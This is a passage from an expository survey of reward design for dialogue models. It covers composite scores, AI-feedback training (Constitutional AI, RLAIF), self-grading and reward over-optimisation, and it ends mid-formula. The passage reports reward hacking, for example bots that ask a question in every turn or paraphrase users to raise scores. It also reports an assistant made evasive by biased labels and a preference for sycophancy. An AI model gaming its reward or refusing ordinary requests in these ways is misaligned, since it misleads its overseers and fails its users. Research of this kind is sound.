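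The longer conversations are weaker evidence than the judges' verdicts, because the rule for ending a conversation was based on dull phrases and repetition, the same faults the reward penalised.

The repetition score also missed longer cycles, because it compares a turn only with the same speaker's previous one. In some of the final model's conversations, the speakers asked each other's name and age again and again. Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward can cover everything that makes a good conversation, and that the reward should ideally come from people.

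### Rewards read from users' reactions

Users' messages contain some of this human feedback, so researchers can collect it without asking for ratings. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They computed seven scores from these logs and added them with roughly equal weights.

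| Score | How the software computes it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.5 for a question word in the bot's reply, 0.5 for a question mark | 0.157 |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's response | 0.153 |
| Words elicited | Number of words in the user's response | 0.148 |
| Sentiment | Positivity of the user's response, from a model that predicts emojis | 0.142 |
| Change in sentiment | Whether the most positive moment came after the most negative one | 0.142 |
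| Similarity | Closeness of the embeddings of the user's message and the bot's reply | 0.138 |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with more credit for later replies | 0.120 |

The researchers trained new bots offline, using only the stored logs, so that users would not talk to a half-trained bot. They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward that would follow each possible next word. Because the vocabulary has 20,000 words, the logs contain no evidence about most choices. Some of the network's estimates for these choices are much too high, and a policy that picks the word with the highest estimate tends to pick those.

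The main remedy was a KL penalty for moving away from the starting language model, equivalent to a β of 2 in the RLHF objective. The researchers also computed each estimate five times with random parts of the network switched off and used the lowest result.

Without the KL penalty, the bot exploited the question score. It asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens allowed in each reply, with text such as "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting". With the penalty, the bots wrote realistic sentences and became more polite and cheerful, although no score rewarded politeness directly.

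Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 crowd workers, who chatted with the bots for at least three turns and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. The five ratings add up to a total between 5 and 35. The basic bot without the penalty got 11.9, and the best bot with it got 14.7. But the starting model, with no reinforcement learning, got 18.6, according to the appendix to the researchers' next paper. They acknowledged in a footnote that training had improved users' measured reactions but not the quality ratings.

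That paper, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), describes a larger experiment with 45,179 pairs. This time, the researchers checked 30 candidate scores against the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes that some users had given. They kept eight scores that were higher for replies with positive votes. Conversation length and reply specificity failed this check.

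Four of the chosen scores had a weight of 0.15. Two of these measured the bot's similarity to the user, by word overlap and by embeddings, and two measured how well it avoided repetition, within a reply and across the conversation. The user's sentiment, the user's laughter, the bot's sentiment and the bot's questions each had a weight of 0.10. The researchers tried only three sets of weights and chose among them by chatting with the bots. The reward needed no paid ratings, but its design depended on human votes and the researchers' impressions.

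A new group of 80 crowd workers gave the ratings, 40 per bot. The last column combines the automatic measures of users' reactions on a standardised scale.

| Bot | Total rating (of 35) | Diversity rating (of 7) | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0 | 4.1 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning without a KL penalty | 8.7 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with a KL penalty | 12.2 | 2.7 | 0.10 |
| Variant with a softer estimate of future reward | 11.3 | 2.3 | 0.25 |

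The last bot drew the most positive reactions, which were the training signal, yet people rated it almost five points below the starting model. The 95% confidence intervals are less than two points either way, so this gap is unlikely to be noise.

Repetition explains part of the gap. The trained bots repeated themselves more, despite two scores meant to discourage it, and they lost the most points on diversity. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the bots settled on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards because the logs were too small. They also say that their scores probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

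The researchers also trained bots on one score at a time, which allows a rough test of whether combining scores helped. In the 2020 experiment, the single-score bots got totals from 12.1 to 15.5, all higher than the 11.3 of the composite-reward bot trained by the same method. The bot trained only to avoid repetition did best. But the numbers of raters and bots suggest that a separate group of 40 people judged the single-score bots. In the 2019 experiment, the composite bot's 14.7 was near the top of the single-score range of 12.4 to 15.4. Together, the experiments don't show that combining scores was harmful, but they give no sign that it helped much.

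Both papers also conclude that users' reactions are a better training signal than explicit votes, because users rarely vote. The evidence is mixed. In 2019, a bot trained on user sentiment scored 15.4 and one trained on votes scored 13.0. In 2020, the corresponding totals were 14.4 and 14.5.

### Scores for single turns, then for whole dialogues

A reply can be good on its own without moving the conversation forward. In *LSTDial*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore trained dialogue models in two stages, each using three equally weighted scores.

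The first stage scores single turns for fluency, relevance and diversity. The relevance scorer is a compatibility classifier of the kind described earlier. This stage doesn't use reinforcement learning. It subtracts the average score F from the ordinary training loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the human reply:

L = L_prediction − 15·F

Normally, the choice of one word over another is all-or-nothing, so the algorithm can't calculate how a small change to the model would affect the score. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the scorers a blend of all possible words, weighted by the model's probabilities. Because the blend changes smoothly with the model, the algorithm can calculate the effect on the score.

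The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with scores for engagement, coherence and informativeness. For each reply, the reward has two parts:

1. The three scorers rate the conversation up to and including the reply.
2. A simulated user, played by a Microsoft dialogue model called GODEL, writes several possible responses. The first-stage scorers select the best of these and rate how well they follow from the reply.

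Selecting the best simulated responses makes the second part optimistic, since a real user might give one of the others.

Three postgraduate students rated 100 replies from each model on a scale from 1 to 3. The table shows their ratings for PLATO, a dialogue model with 132 million parameters, before and after the two stages. The last column shows how closely each automatic score correlated with the students' ratings.

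| Property | PLATO | PLATO after both stages | Scorer's correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 2.14 | 2.67 | 0.24 |
| Relevance | 2.02 | 2.55 | 0.48 |
| Diversity | 1.94 | 2.19 | 0.35 |
| Engagement | 1.58 | 2.41 | 0.28 |
| Coherence | 1.86 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Informativeness | 2.11 | 2.25 | 0.34 |

The students noticed a gain in every property, although the automatic scores correlated only weakly with their judgements. The largest gain was in engagement, where the correlation was 0.28. This is possible because training averages over thousands of replies, so random errors largely cancel. A weak scorer can improve the model as long as its errors don't favour some feature that the model can easily produce.

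Length may be such a feature. The average PLATO reply grew from 8.3 to 11.2 tokens, and a longer reply can look more engaging without being better. The students also rated only the six properties that the reward measured. They didn't say which model they would rather talk to, so we can't tell from the ratings whether training harmed a quality the reward didn't measure.

Ye and colleagues separated the two stages by training a small, basic network on each one alone. Turn-level training gave the better relevance rating, 1.95 compared with 1.43, but its engagement rating was 1.04, almost the lowest possible. Dialogue-level training gave an engagement rating of 1.67. So people mainly noticed the properties that each version was rewarded for.

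The method also had less effect on a stronger model. In a reproduction of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of distinct words rose from 13.2% to 15.1%, but most other automatic measures hardly changed. The students rated only PLATO and the small network.

### Twelve impressions of a conversation

In *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025) started with 1,600 Japanese conversations between people and a chatbot. Each conversation had 32 turns and came with human ratings from 0 to 10 on twelve statements, such as "I enjoyed interacting with the system". The statements cover impressions such as consistency, empathy, personality, trust, ease of continuing the dialogue, and agency, which here means that the system seemed to speak from its own perspective.

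The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict all twelve ratings from the conversation. They trained it on 80% of the conversations and tested it on 10%, or about 160. The table shows the range of Spearman correlations between its predictions and the human ratings across the twelve impressions.

| Scorer | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with a prompt | 0.18 | 0.41 |
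| Fine-tuned model, 1.8 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned model, 7 billion parameters | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The 7-billion-parameter scorer's correlations are surprisingly high, given that people tend to differ on such personal impressions. They also come from long conversations with one older chatbot. The scorer may have been less accurate in the training experiment, where it judged newer models' replies in four-turn dialogues about emotional situations.

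Yoshida and colleagues then used the scorer to train two Japanese chat models, calm and youri, each with 7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for each impression, once with PPO and once with DPO, producing 48 trained models. For DPO, the model generated two replies to the same dialogue, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred reply. Every run used a single score, so the experiment tested possible components of a composite reward but did not combine them.

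DPO raised the score used in training by an average of 0.58 points for calm and 0.41 for youri, on the scale from 0 to 10. PPO hardly changed it, and sometimes lowered it. The researchers ran DPO for 120 passes through the data and PPO for two, so the difference in results may not be due to the algorithms alone.

For each impression, one person looked at 100 items and ranked three replies, one each from the starting model, the PPO version and the DPO version. Rank 1 was the best, and ties were possible. The table shows the change in the trained score after DPO and the change in average rank.

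| Impression | Score, calm | Rank, calm | Score, youri | Rank, youri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | +0.40 | 2.19 → 1.44 | +0.31 | 1.97 → 1.63 |
| Personality | +0.59 | 2.14 → 1.36 | +0.54 | 2.01 → 1.58 |
| Trust | +0.47 | 2.10 → 1.56 | +0.40 | 1.90 → 1.54 |
| Consistency | +0.55 | 1.91 → 1.69 | +0.45 | 1.48 → 1.50 |
| Agency | +0.76 | 1.76 → 1.84 | +0.48 | 1.62 → 1.59 |
| Ease of continuing | +0.53 | 1.74 → 2.01 | +0.36 | 1.73 → 1.90 |

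For each chat model, the DPO version ranked better than the starting model on ten of the twelve impressions. The rater clearly noticed the gains in empathy, personality and trust. Ease of continuing the dialogue improved in the automatic score, but the rater ranked the trained replies lower for both models. The largest score gain of all was for agency in the calm model, but its rank got slightly worse. The scorer's correlation with human ratings was 0.79 for both ease of continuing and agency, so good agreement on the test conversations didn't guarantee a real improvement.

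Yoshida and colleagues also report how often a trained reply ranked at least as high as the original one. These percentages are inflated because a tie counts as a win, so a model whose replies all tied with the originals would win 100% of the time. The DPO version of calm trained for agency won 57% of the time despite its worse average rank.

For calm, PPO changed the trained score by no more than 0.04 points, yet the rater ranked its replies above the original ones on all twelve impressions. PPO may have changed something that the rater liked but the scorer didn't measure. With only one rater, the result could also reflect that person's taste.

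The same person rated how natural each reply was, from 1 to 5.

| Model | Before training | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 2.47 | 2.58 | 2.74 |
| youri | 2.08 | 1.80 | 2.04 |

These are averages over the twelve impressions. Training made calm's replies somewhat more natural, while youri's did not improve with DPO and got worse with PPO. In youri's worst case, PPO training for ease raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the starting model, from 22 to 914. The replies were also poor in absolute terms. Only two of the 48 trained models averaged more than 3 on the rating scale, where 2 meant "unnatural" and 3 meant "somewhat undesirable".

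Dull replies were one reason for the mismatch between the scorer and the rater. Yoshida and colleagues found that replies such as "Yes" or "I think it's good" got high scores for impressions they barely conveyed. They suggest that people's ratings of the original conversations partly reflected how natural the chatbot sounded, so the scorer learned to reward anything that sounded natural. If several of the twelve scores share this flaw, their sum would reward dull replies several times over.

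### Single and joint rewards in spoken dialogue

Spoken dialogue has properties that text lacks, such as natural sound and a fitting tone of voice. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that earlier work on training speech systems with human or AI feedback had mostly used one reward for the meaning of each utterance. Their system combines rewards for meaning, audio quality and consistent emotion.

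The training method is DPO, which needs some adjustment for duplex systems. A duplex system can listen and speak at the same time, so it produces its response in short blocks, often before the user has finished. But a preference between two responses applies to a whole turn. Arora and colleagues therefore combine the log-probabilities of all the blocks in a turn and apply the DPO loss to the result. They trained duplex models this way, as well as models that take turns and write out intermediate reasoning before they speak.

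They report that training on a single reward mainly improved the metric it targeted, while training on the rewards together improved both meaning and how natural the output sounded. The first finding matches the results for LSTDial, where each stage mainly improved what it measured. This is a good reason to include every important property in the reward. But the metrics are only proxies, so listeners may not hear an improvement in them.

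### Therapy-style replies with a language model as judge

In *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation*, Zhang and Ive (2025) tried to cover many properties at once in a system meant to suggest replies to therapists. They fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 815 dialogues adapted from the television series *In Treatment*. They then trained it with PPO and a KL penalty on a weighted sum of five scores.

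| Score | How the software computes it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional alignment | Match between the emotion label that the model writes after its reply and the label in the data | 1.2 |
| Text quality | Rules against repetition and meaningless text | 1.1 |
| Relevance | Cosine similarity between the embeddings of the reply and the user's message | 1.1 |
| Empathy | Output of an empathy classifier | 0.7 |
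| Sentiment | Output of a classifier for positive and negative text | 0.7 |

Zhang and Ive included several scores partly to prevent reward hacking. For example, a reply containing only punctuation could score high for neutral emotion but would lose points for text quality. They chose the weights after preliminary experiments, without a systematic search.

The clearest gain was in a score the model was trained on, its accuracy in writing the correct emotion label. This reached 99.3% after reinforcement learning, up from either 95.4% or 92.3%, as the paper gives both figures. The result is weak evidence about the replies themselves, because neutral labels dominated the data and the model learned to favour them.

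For a broader assessment, Zhang and Ive asked GPT-4o mini to grade 100 replies from each model on six criteria, from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 1.66 before reinforcement learning to 1.72 after. Relevance rose from 1.74 to 1.83, and practical helpfulness from 1.48 to 1.49. All these scores are near the bottom of the scale.

The human evaluation was a manual inspection of 50 samples, mainly to check the judge, rather than a comparison by independent raters. In that inspection, about 20 of the judge's 50 scores were considered too low. If so many scores are doubtful, a difference of 0.06 points can't show that reinforcement learning improved the replies.

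The inspection found replies that only restated the user's message, which embedding similarity tends to reward. When a user wrote that an ex kept texting and that they didn't know how to respond, the model sometimes answered "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suggest that the relevance score had too much weight. Lowering the weight would reduce the reward for such replies, but the score would still rate a paraphrase above useful advice in different words.

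## AI feedback and human feedback compared in training

An automatic score can improve a dialogue model but still be a worse training signal than human ratings. To test this, researchers train two copies of a model in the same way, one on labels from people and one on labels from a language model, then ask people to judge both. Training on labels from a language model is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

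### From written principles to comparisons

RLAIF began with Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human comparisons, often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies. In the new method, people still compared replies for helpfulness, but a model compared them for harmlessness.

1. Anthropic trained a first model on human helpfulness comparisons alone. This model answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest.
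2. The model criticised each of its replies in light of a written principle, then rewrote the reply. It did this four times per prompt, with a randomly chosen principle each time.
3. Anthropic fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten replies, along with helpful replies to ordinary requests.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then read the conversation, the two replies and one of 16 principles, and answered a multiple-choice question about which reply was better. One principle asked which reply a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
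5. The feedback model's probabilities for the answers "A" and "B" became the label. If they were 0.7 and 0.3, the reward model learned to predict a 70% chance that A is the better reply.
6. Anthropic mixed these 182,831 AI comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning.

People therefore supplied about 43% of the comparisons. They also wrote the principles and the sample judgements in the feedback model's prompt.

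Anthropic also tried letting the feedback model reason in writing before it answered. The reasoning usually stated which reply was better, so the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1 and its labels were overconfident. Anthropic limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so a label of 0.97 became 0.6. In the formula for paired comparisons, this reduces the implied difference in reward from about 3.5 points to 0.4. Without the limit, the trained models gave more extreme replies.

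Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both properties, and it was almost never evasive. But the comparison favoured the AI labels, because Anthropic told these crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers who supplied the older training labels had not been told this, so the human-feedback model had learned a different goal from the one tested. The two models also started reinforcement learning from different points, since only the constitutional one had first learned from rewritten replies. The experiment shows that written principles can replace human harmlessness labels, but not that a model applies the same instructions better than people do.

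### The same training with human or AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), Google researchers ran a cleaner comparison by having a language model label pairs of replies that people had already compared. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a conversation and giving harmless ones.

The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the labeller was the largest. The researchers gave the labeller each pair in both orders and averaged the two sets of probabilities. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each reward model to train a policy with the same algorithm and KL penalty.

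Three human evaluators ranked the replies for each of about 2,000 items across the tests, without knowing the replies' source. The table shows how often evaluators preferred the first model in each comparison. The starting model had supervised training but no reinforcement learning.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
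|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback over starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback over starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback over human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The adjusted figures estimate what the raters would have chosen if both replies had been the same length. For summaries, the adjustment removes about half the gain from either kind of feedback, since both trained models wrote summaries more than 20% longer than the starting model's. The adjustment hardly changes the comparison between AI and human feedback, which showed no statistically significant difference on either task.

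For harmless dialogue, raters judged 64% of the starting model's replies harmless, compared with 76% after training with human feedback and 88% after training with AI feedback. The difference between human and AI feedback is statistically significant, but these percentages don't measure helpfulness. A model that refused every request would get close to 100%, so the result doesn't show that AI feedback produced the better assistant.

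The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate at predicting held-out human choices. On helpful dialogue, for example, their accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 76.0% for reward models trained on human labels. The test labels came from the same collection as the human training labels, which gave the human-trained models an advantage. Even if the difference in accuracy is real, a less accurate reward model may not produce a worse policy. Lee and colleagues compared two prompts for the labeller on the summarising task, and the prompt that resulted in the less accurate reward model (74.2% instead of 77.9%) resulted in the better policy.

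Both policies also depended on some AI judgement separate from the labels. The researchers saved several versions of each policy during training and chose the final one partly by asking a language model which gave better replies and partly by reading a dozen examples. Training on human labels and also using people to choose the final version might give a different result.

Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels at 2023 prices. If the two were equal in quality, a developer with a fixed budget would have a strong reason to use AI feedback.

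### Scoring replies without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also had a language model score each new reply during training, to keep the reward reliable as the policy changed. They call this method direct RLAIF.

The scoring model reads the conversation and the reply, then assigns a probability to each mark from 1 to 10. The score is the average mark, weighted by these probabilities:

s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i | y, x), for i from 1 to 10

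If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a mark of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. This average distinguishes replies that would all get a 7 if the model gave only a single mark. The researchers then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, or 65% after the adjustment for length. In helpful dialogue, they preferred the trained model 66% of the time. The smallest PaLM 2 did the scoring in both cases. Another policy was trained with a reward model that had learned from the same small model's comparisons. Raters preferred the directly trained policy's summaries to that policy's 60% of the time, or 56% after the adjustment.

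A practical drawback of direct scoring is that the language model must grade every reply during training, whereas using a reward model requires the large labeller only once, to prepare the reward model's training data.

### One preference model for each principle

The label in these experiments was a single judgement of which reply was better. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) split this into separate judgements on about a dozen principles. Its method is therefore the closest AI-feedback counterpart of a composite reward. The principles included repetitiveness and understandability, which concern the text itself. Others included relevance and context, which concern the reply's fit with the conversation, and helpfulness, which is close to answer satisfaction.

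For each pair of replies, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged which was better on one principle, with an instruction to ignore everything else. A separate preference model, also called a reward model, then learned to score replies on that principle. During PPO training, a formula combined all the scores into one reward.

Williams compared seven formulas. Three of them, the weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean, correspond to rules described earlier; the geometric mean ranks replies in the same order as the product. A fourth uses a low quantile, the score that one-third of the principles fall at or below. The table applies the other three to the invented scores for the flight replies, where A is the plain correct answer, B is sympathy without an answer and C is a fluent remark about refunds.

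| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum, with T = 0.1 | Σ R_i·e^(−R_i/T) / Σ e^(−R_i/T) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.20 | A |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement, with λ = 1 | mean − λ · variance | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.56 | B |
| Median | the middle score | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | C |

The soft minimum gives most of the weight to a reply's lowest scores and some to the rest, so it breaks the tie between A and B that the plain minimum leaves. The median doesn't depend on how low the lowest score is, so C ranks first even though it fails to answer.

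Although the formulas can disagree completely, Williams found no clear difference between them in practice. The six he tested on predicting human choices, all but the disagreement penalty, did about equally well, and each did better than a single preference model trained on general principles. When he used the formulas to train GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of the results differed by no more than noise. This is likely because a reply that is better on several related principles tends to score higher under most formulas. The result is less reassuring for a composite of only three scores, where one bad score can decide the outcome.

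Crowdworkers judged the two most interesting models. They talked with two models at once, saw a reply from each at every turn, and chose the better one or declared a tie. Conversations averaged 5.2 turns, and each comparison produced more than 4,000 judgements. To keep out workers who used chatbots, Williams screened workers with a riddle that language models usually got wrong, and later discarded about 13% of the data because a detector flagged it as possibly AI-written.

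The crowdworkers preferred Llama-2-7B trained on separate principles to the same model trained on a single preference model by a large margin. Another version of Llama, trained on separate preference models based on GPT-2 medium, did as well as the version trained on one preference model of Llama's own size. GPT-2 medium has about one-twentieth as many parameters as Llama-2-7B, so splitting the judgement made up for much weaker scorers. But GPT-4 Turbo's evaluations suggest that the advantage shrinks as the policy gets larger, and Llama-2-7B is far smaller than current assistants. Both methods used AI labels, so the experiment doesn't show how separate AI scores would compare with human feedback.

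Human preferences still influenced the weighted sum, because Williams fitted its weights to a set of human choices. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which means that the replies people chose were more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A single reward model would have learned this preference without anyone noticing. With separate scores, a developer can set the sycophancy weight to zero, although this slightly lowers the measured agreement with human choices.

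*LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that postpones the choice of weights. The method learns a separate reward model from each teacher's feedback and produces a set of policies that balance the teachers' goals differently.

### The stronger-teacher objection

AI feedback could look better than it is if the judge is more capable than the model that wrote the policy's first training examples. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, argue that this gap was common. Many open projects first trained a model to imitate GPT-3.5's replies, then used GPT-4 to compare replies for reinforcement learning. The second step improved the model, but perhaps only because GPT-4 was more capable than GPT-3.5.

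The obvious test is to let the policy imitate GPT-4 directly. The researchers used one set of single-turn prompts to train base models from several families in two ways:

- RLAIF. The model imitated GPT-3.5's replies to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared pairs of replies, and the model learned from these comparisons through DPO.
- Imitation. The model learned to reproduce GPT-4's own replies to all the prompts, with no comparisons.

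RLAIF often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5, but imitation of GPT-4 matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. When the researchers also used GPT-4's replies for the first step of RLAIF, training on the AI's comparisons added little or nothing. The pattern was the same with Claude in place of GPT-4.

The test favored RLAIF in one respect, because the same model, with the same instructions, supplied the training comparisons and judged the final replies. Imitation still did well, but no people judged the replies, so the result reflects only GPT-4's and Claude's judgments.

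Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible cause with a simulation of 100 possible replies. A weak policy mostly gives replies around the 40th percentile of quality, while a strong teacher gives replies around the 80th. Training on comparisons between the weak policy's own replies makes its better ones more likely, but those are still mediocre. Training it to imitate the teacher raises it to the teacher's level. The simulation also suggests that comparisons should help only if the policy already produces some replies better than the teacher's typical ones.

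The Google experiments partly answer this objection. In one, the smallest PaLM 2 labelled the summaries instead of the largest, so the labeller was the same size as the policy. Raters still preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after the adjustment for length. In the helpful dialogue experiment with direct scoring, the scoring model was also the starting policy. The improvement there can't have come from a stronger teacher, so a model can sometimes recognise a better reply more reliably than it produces one.

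Williams's small preference models were weak, but GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied their labels, so the result doesn't provide a similar answer, even though it appears to.

The objection therefore seems to hold for many open projects of 2023 but not for RLAIF in general. Imitation is the better first choice for a developer who can get good replies from a stronger model, since it is simpler and generating a reply can cost less than comparing two. The developer of the strongest available model has no better model to imitate. Many components of a composite reward, such as repetition counters and toxicity classifiers, can't be imitated either, because they only score replies.

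Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their finding to human feedback. People may lack the patience or knowledge to write the detailed answers they prefer, so human comparisons can teach a model something that human-written examples don't contain.

### Random errors and shared biases

People who label replies differ in expertise, attention and values. The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes a common way to model this, which adds a reliability β to the formula for paired comparisons (a different β from the one in the KL penalty):

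P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( β · ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) )

If response A's reward is one point higher than response B's, a rater with β = 2 chooses A about 88% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.5 chooses it about 62% of the time. A language model without random sampling normally produces the same label for the same prompt, so its labels contain less of this random variation.

Random errors do limited damage if there are enough labels. Suppose careful raters would choose A over B 90% of the time, but a random fifth of the labels are reversed. The share of labels favoring A falls to 74%, and the estimated difference in reward falls from 2.2 points to about 1.0, but A still has the higher estimated reward.

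A consistent bias in the labels is worse than random error. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0.3 points more than a reassuring one, but the judge adds 0.5 points for reassurance. The judge then prefers the reassuring answer about 55% of the time, and collecting more labels from it only makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

An AI labeller's choice between two responses can depend on the order in which it sees them. This position bias affected 18% of pairs for the largest PaLM 2 model and 56% for the smallest. Averaging the labeller's judgements over both orders cancels most of the bias, but does not reduce a preference for reassuring responses. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) may amplify a labeller's biases, and recommend that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine, law and employment.

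People can share a bias too. Anthropic's crowdworkers had instructions that led them to reward refusals, which biased tens of thousands of labels and made the assistant evasive. Correcting this with human feedback requires new labels, whereas a developer using AI feedback can rewrite a principle and run the labelling again. When Anthropic's constitutional models became preachy and accusatory, the researchers changed some principles to discourage this, and the replies seemed to improve.

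### Sending only some comparisons to people

Using both human and AI labels might work best if people and models make different mistakes, but simply pooling the labels doesn't guarantee a gain. When Lee and colleagues trained a reward model for summaries on both, raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained with human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant.

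Constitutional AI has people judge helpfulness and a model judge harmlessness. A finer division would assign each comparison to the model or to people depending on the model's confidence. As an invented example, suppose the model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 comparisons and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the other 2,000. People get 90% of the first group right and 80% of the second. Either alone would be right on 88% of all comparisons. Using the model for the first group and people for the second would raise that to 92%.

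| Who labels what | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| The judge labels everything | 1,200 |
| People label a random 2,000 | 1,200 |
| People label the 2,000 unclear comparisons | 800 |

Both mixed schemes use people for 20% of the labels, but only the targeted one reduces the errors. On the random sample, people correct some of the judge's mistakes on unclear comparisons but make as many new mistakes on clear ones.

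Statisticians have a more exact criterion for which comparisons to send, which Liu, Shi and Sun explain for a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the reply. The information that a label adds about the weights is proportional to

p · (1 − p)

multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the two replies' features. Here p is the predicted probability that a rater chooses the first reply. At p = 0.5 the product is 0.25, while at p = 0.95 it is about 0.05, so the uncertain comparison is worth roughly five times as much if the replies differ equally. The second term matters because two nearly identical replies are also hard to choose between, but a choice between them reveals little.

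The same approach can select raters. Some methods estimate each rater's reliability and send a comparison to the rater likely to add the most information. The survey also describes a 2026 method that selects conversations and raters together, because a rater may be reliable on one subject and careless on another.

Targeting doesn't correct the mistakes that the judge makes with confidence, and the criterion doesn't address this weakness. In the example, all 400 of these mistakes remain and now account for half of the wrong labels. If they follow a pattern, such as a preference for reassuring replies, the policy can learn to exploit it. A developer who relies on a judge's confidence should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases it labels with confidence, to look for patterns rather than to improve the average.

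### Rubrics and self-grading in company systems

Recent company papers describe rewards that mix several kinds of feedback. In the training of Meituan's LongCat-Flash and Alibaba's medical assistant, for example, a model does most of the grading. Human judgement affects the reward through users' clicks, the choice of criteria and any human comparisons used to train a preference model.

Moore Threads AI went further by making the policy its own judge. In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learns from three kinds of data in the same GRPO training:

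- For problems with a known answer, a program checks the model's reply.
- For open-ended requests, the model writes a group of replies, reads them all in a single prompt and gives each a score. These scores become the rewards.
- For sets of existing replies with a known ranking, the model scores the replies, and its reward depends on how well its order matches that ranking.

The last kind trains the model as a judge. The reward is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of reply pairs the model puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Four replies make six pairs, so a model that orders five correctly and one incorrectly receives 5/6 − 1/6, or about 0.67.

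A model trained on its own grades slightly outperformed one trained with a separate reward model. It scored 44.8, compared with 42.2, on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test judged by a language model, and averaged 35.7, compared with 32.7, on reasoning tests. It also became a slightly better judge than the separate reward model, scoring 85.2 on RewardBench compared with 83.6. No people rated the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice the difference.

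Lu and colleagues nevertheless argue that a model can't learn to judge well from its own judgments alone. Without outside preference data, they expect it to exploit the weaknesses of its own scoring, and they say that people should supply those data. Their description of the method also allows AI rankings, which would replace human preferences with another model's.

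## Experiments that measure over-optimisation

Lu and colleagues expect a model that grades its own replies to exploit weaknesses in its grading. For any automatic score, over-optimisation experiments measure when this kind of exploitation starts to outweigh the benefits of training.

To measure over-optimisation, researchers train a policy on a proxy score and, at intervals, also score its replies with a second measure not used in training. Over-optimisation begins when the second measure starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

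Human ratings would be the natural second measure, but drawing a whole curve takes a very large number of them. Most researchers therefore use a gold scorer, a stronger scorer that is not used in training and stands in for the true goal. But the gold scorer is also a model and has its own weaknesses. If both the proxy and the gold scorer rate confident-sounding answers too highly, the two curves stay together and the experiment does not reveal the problem. Such experiments can therefore easily understate the loss of quality that people would notice.

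### Two curves from 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set the pattern for later work. Its gold scorer, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. The researchers used 90,000 of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty.

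The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · ( α − β·d )

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · ( α − β·ln d )

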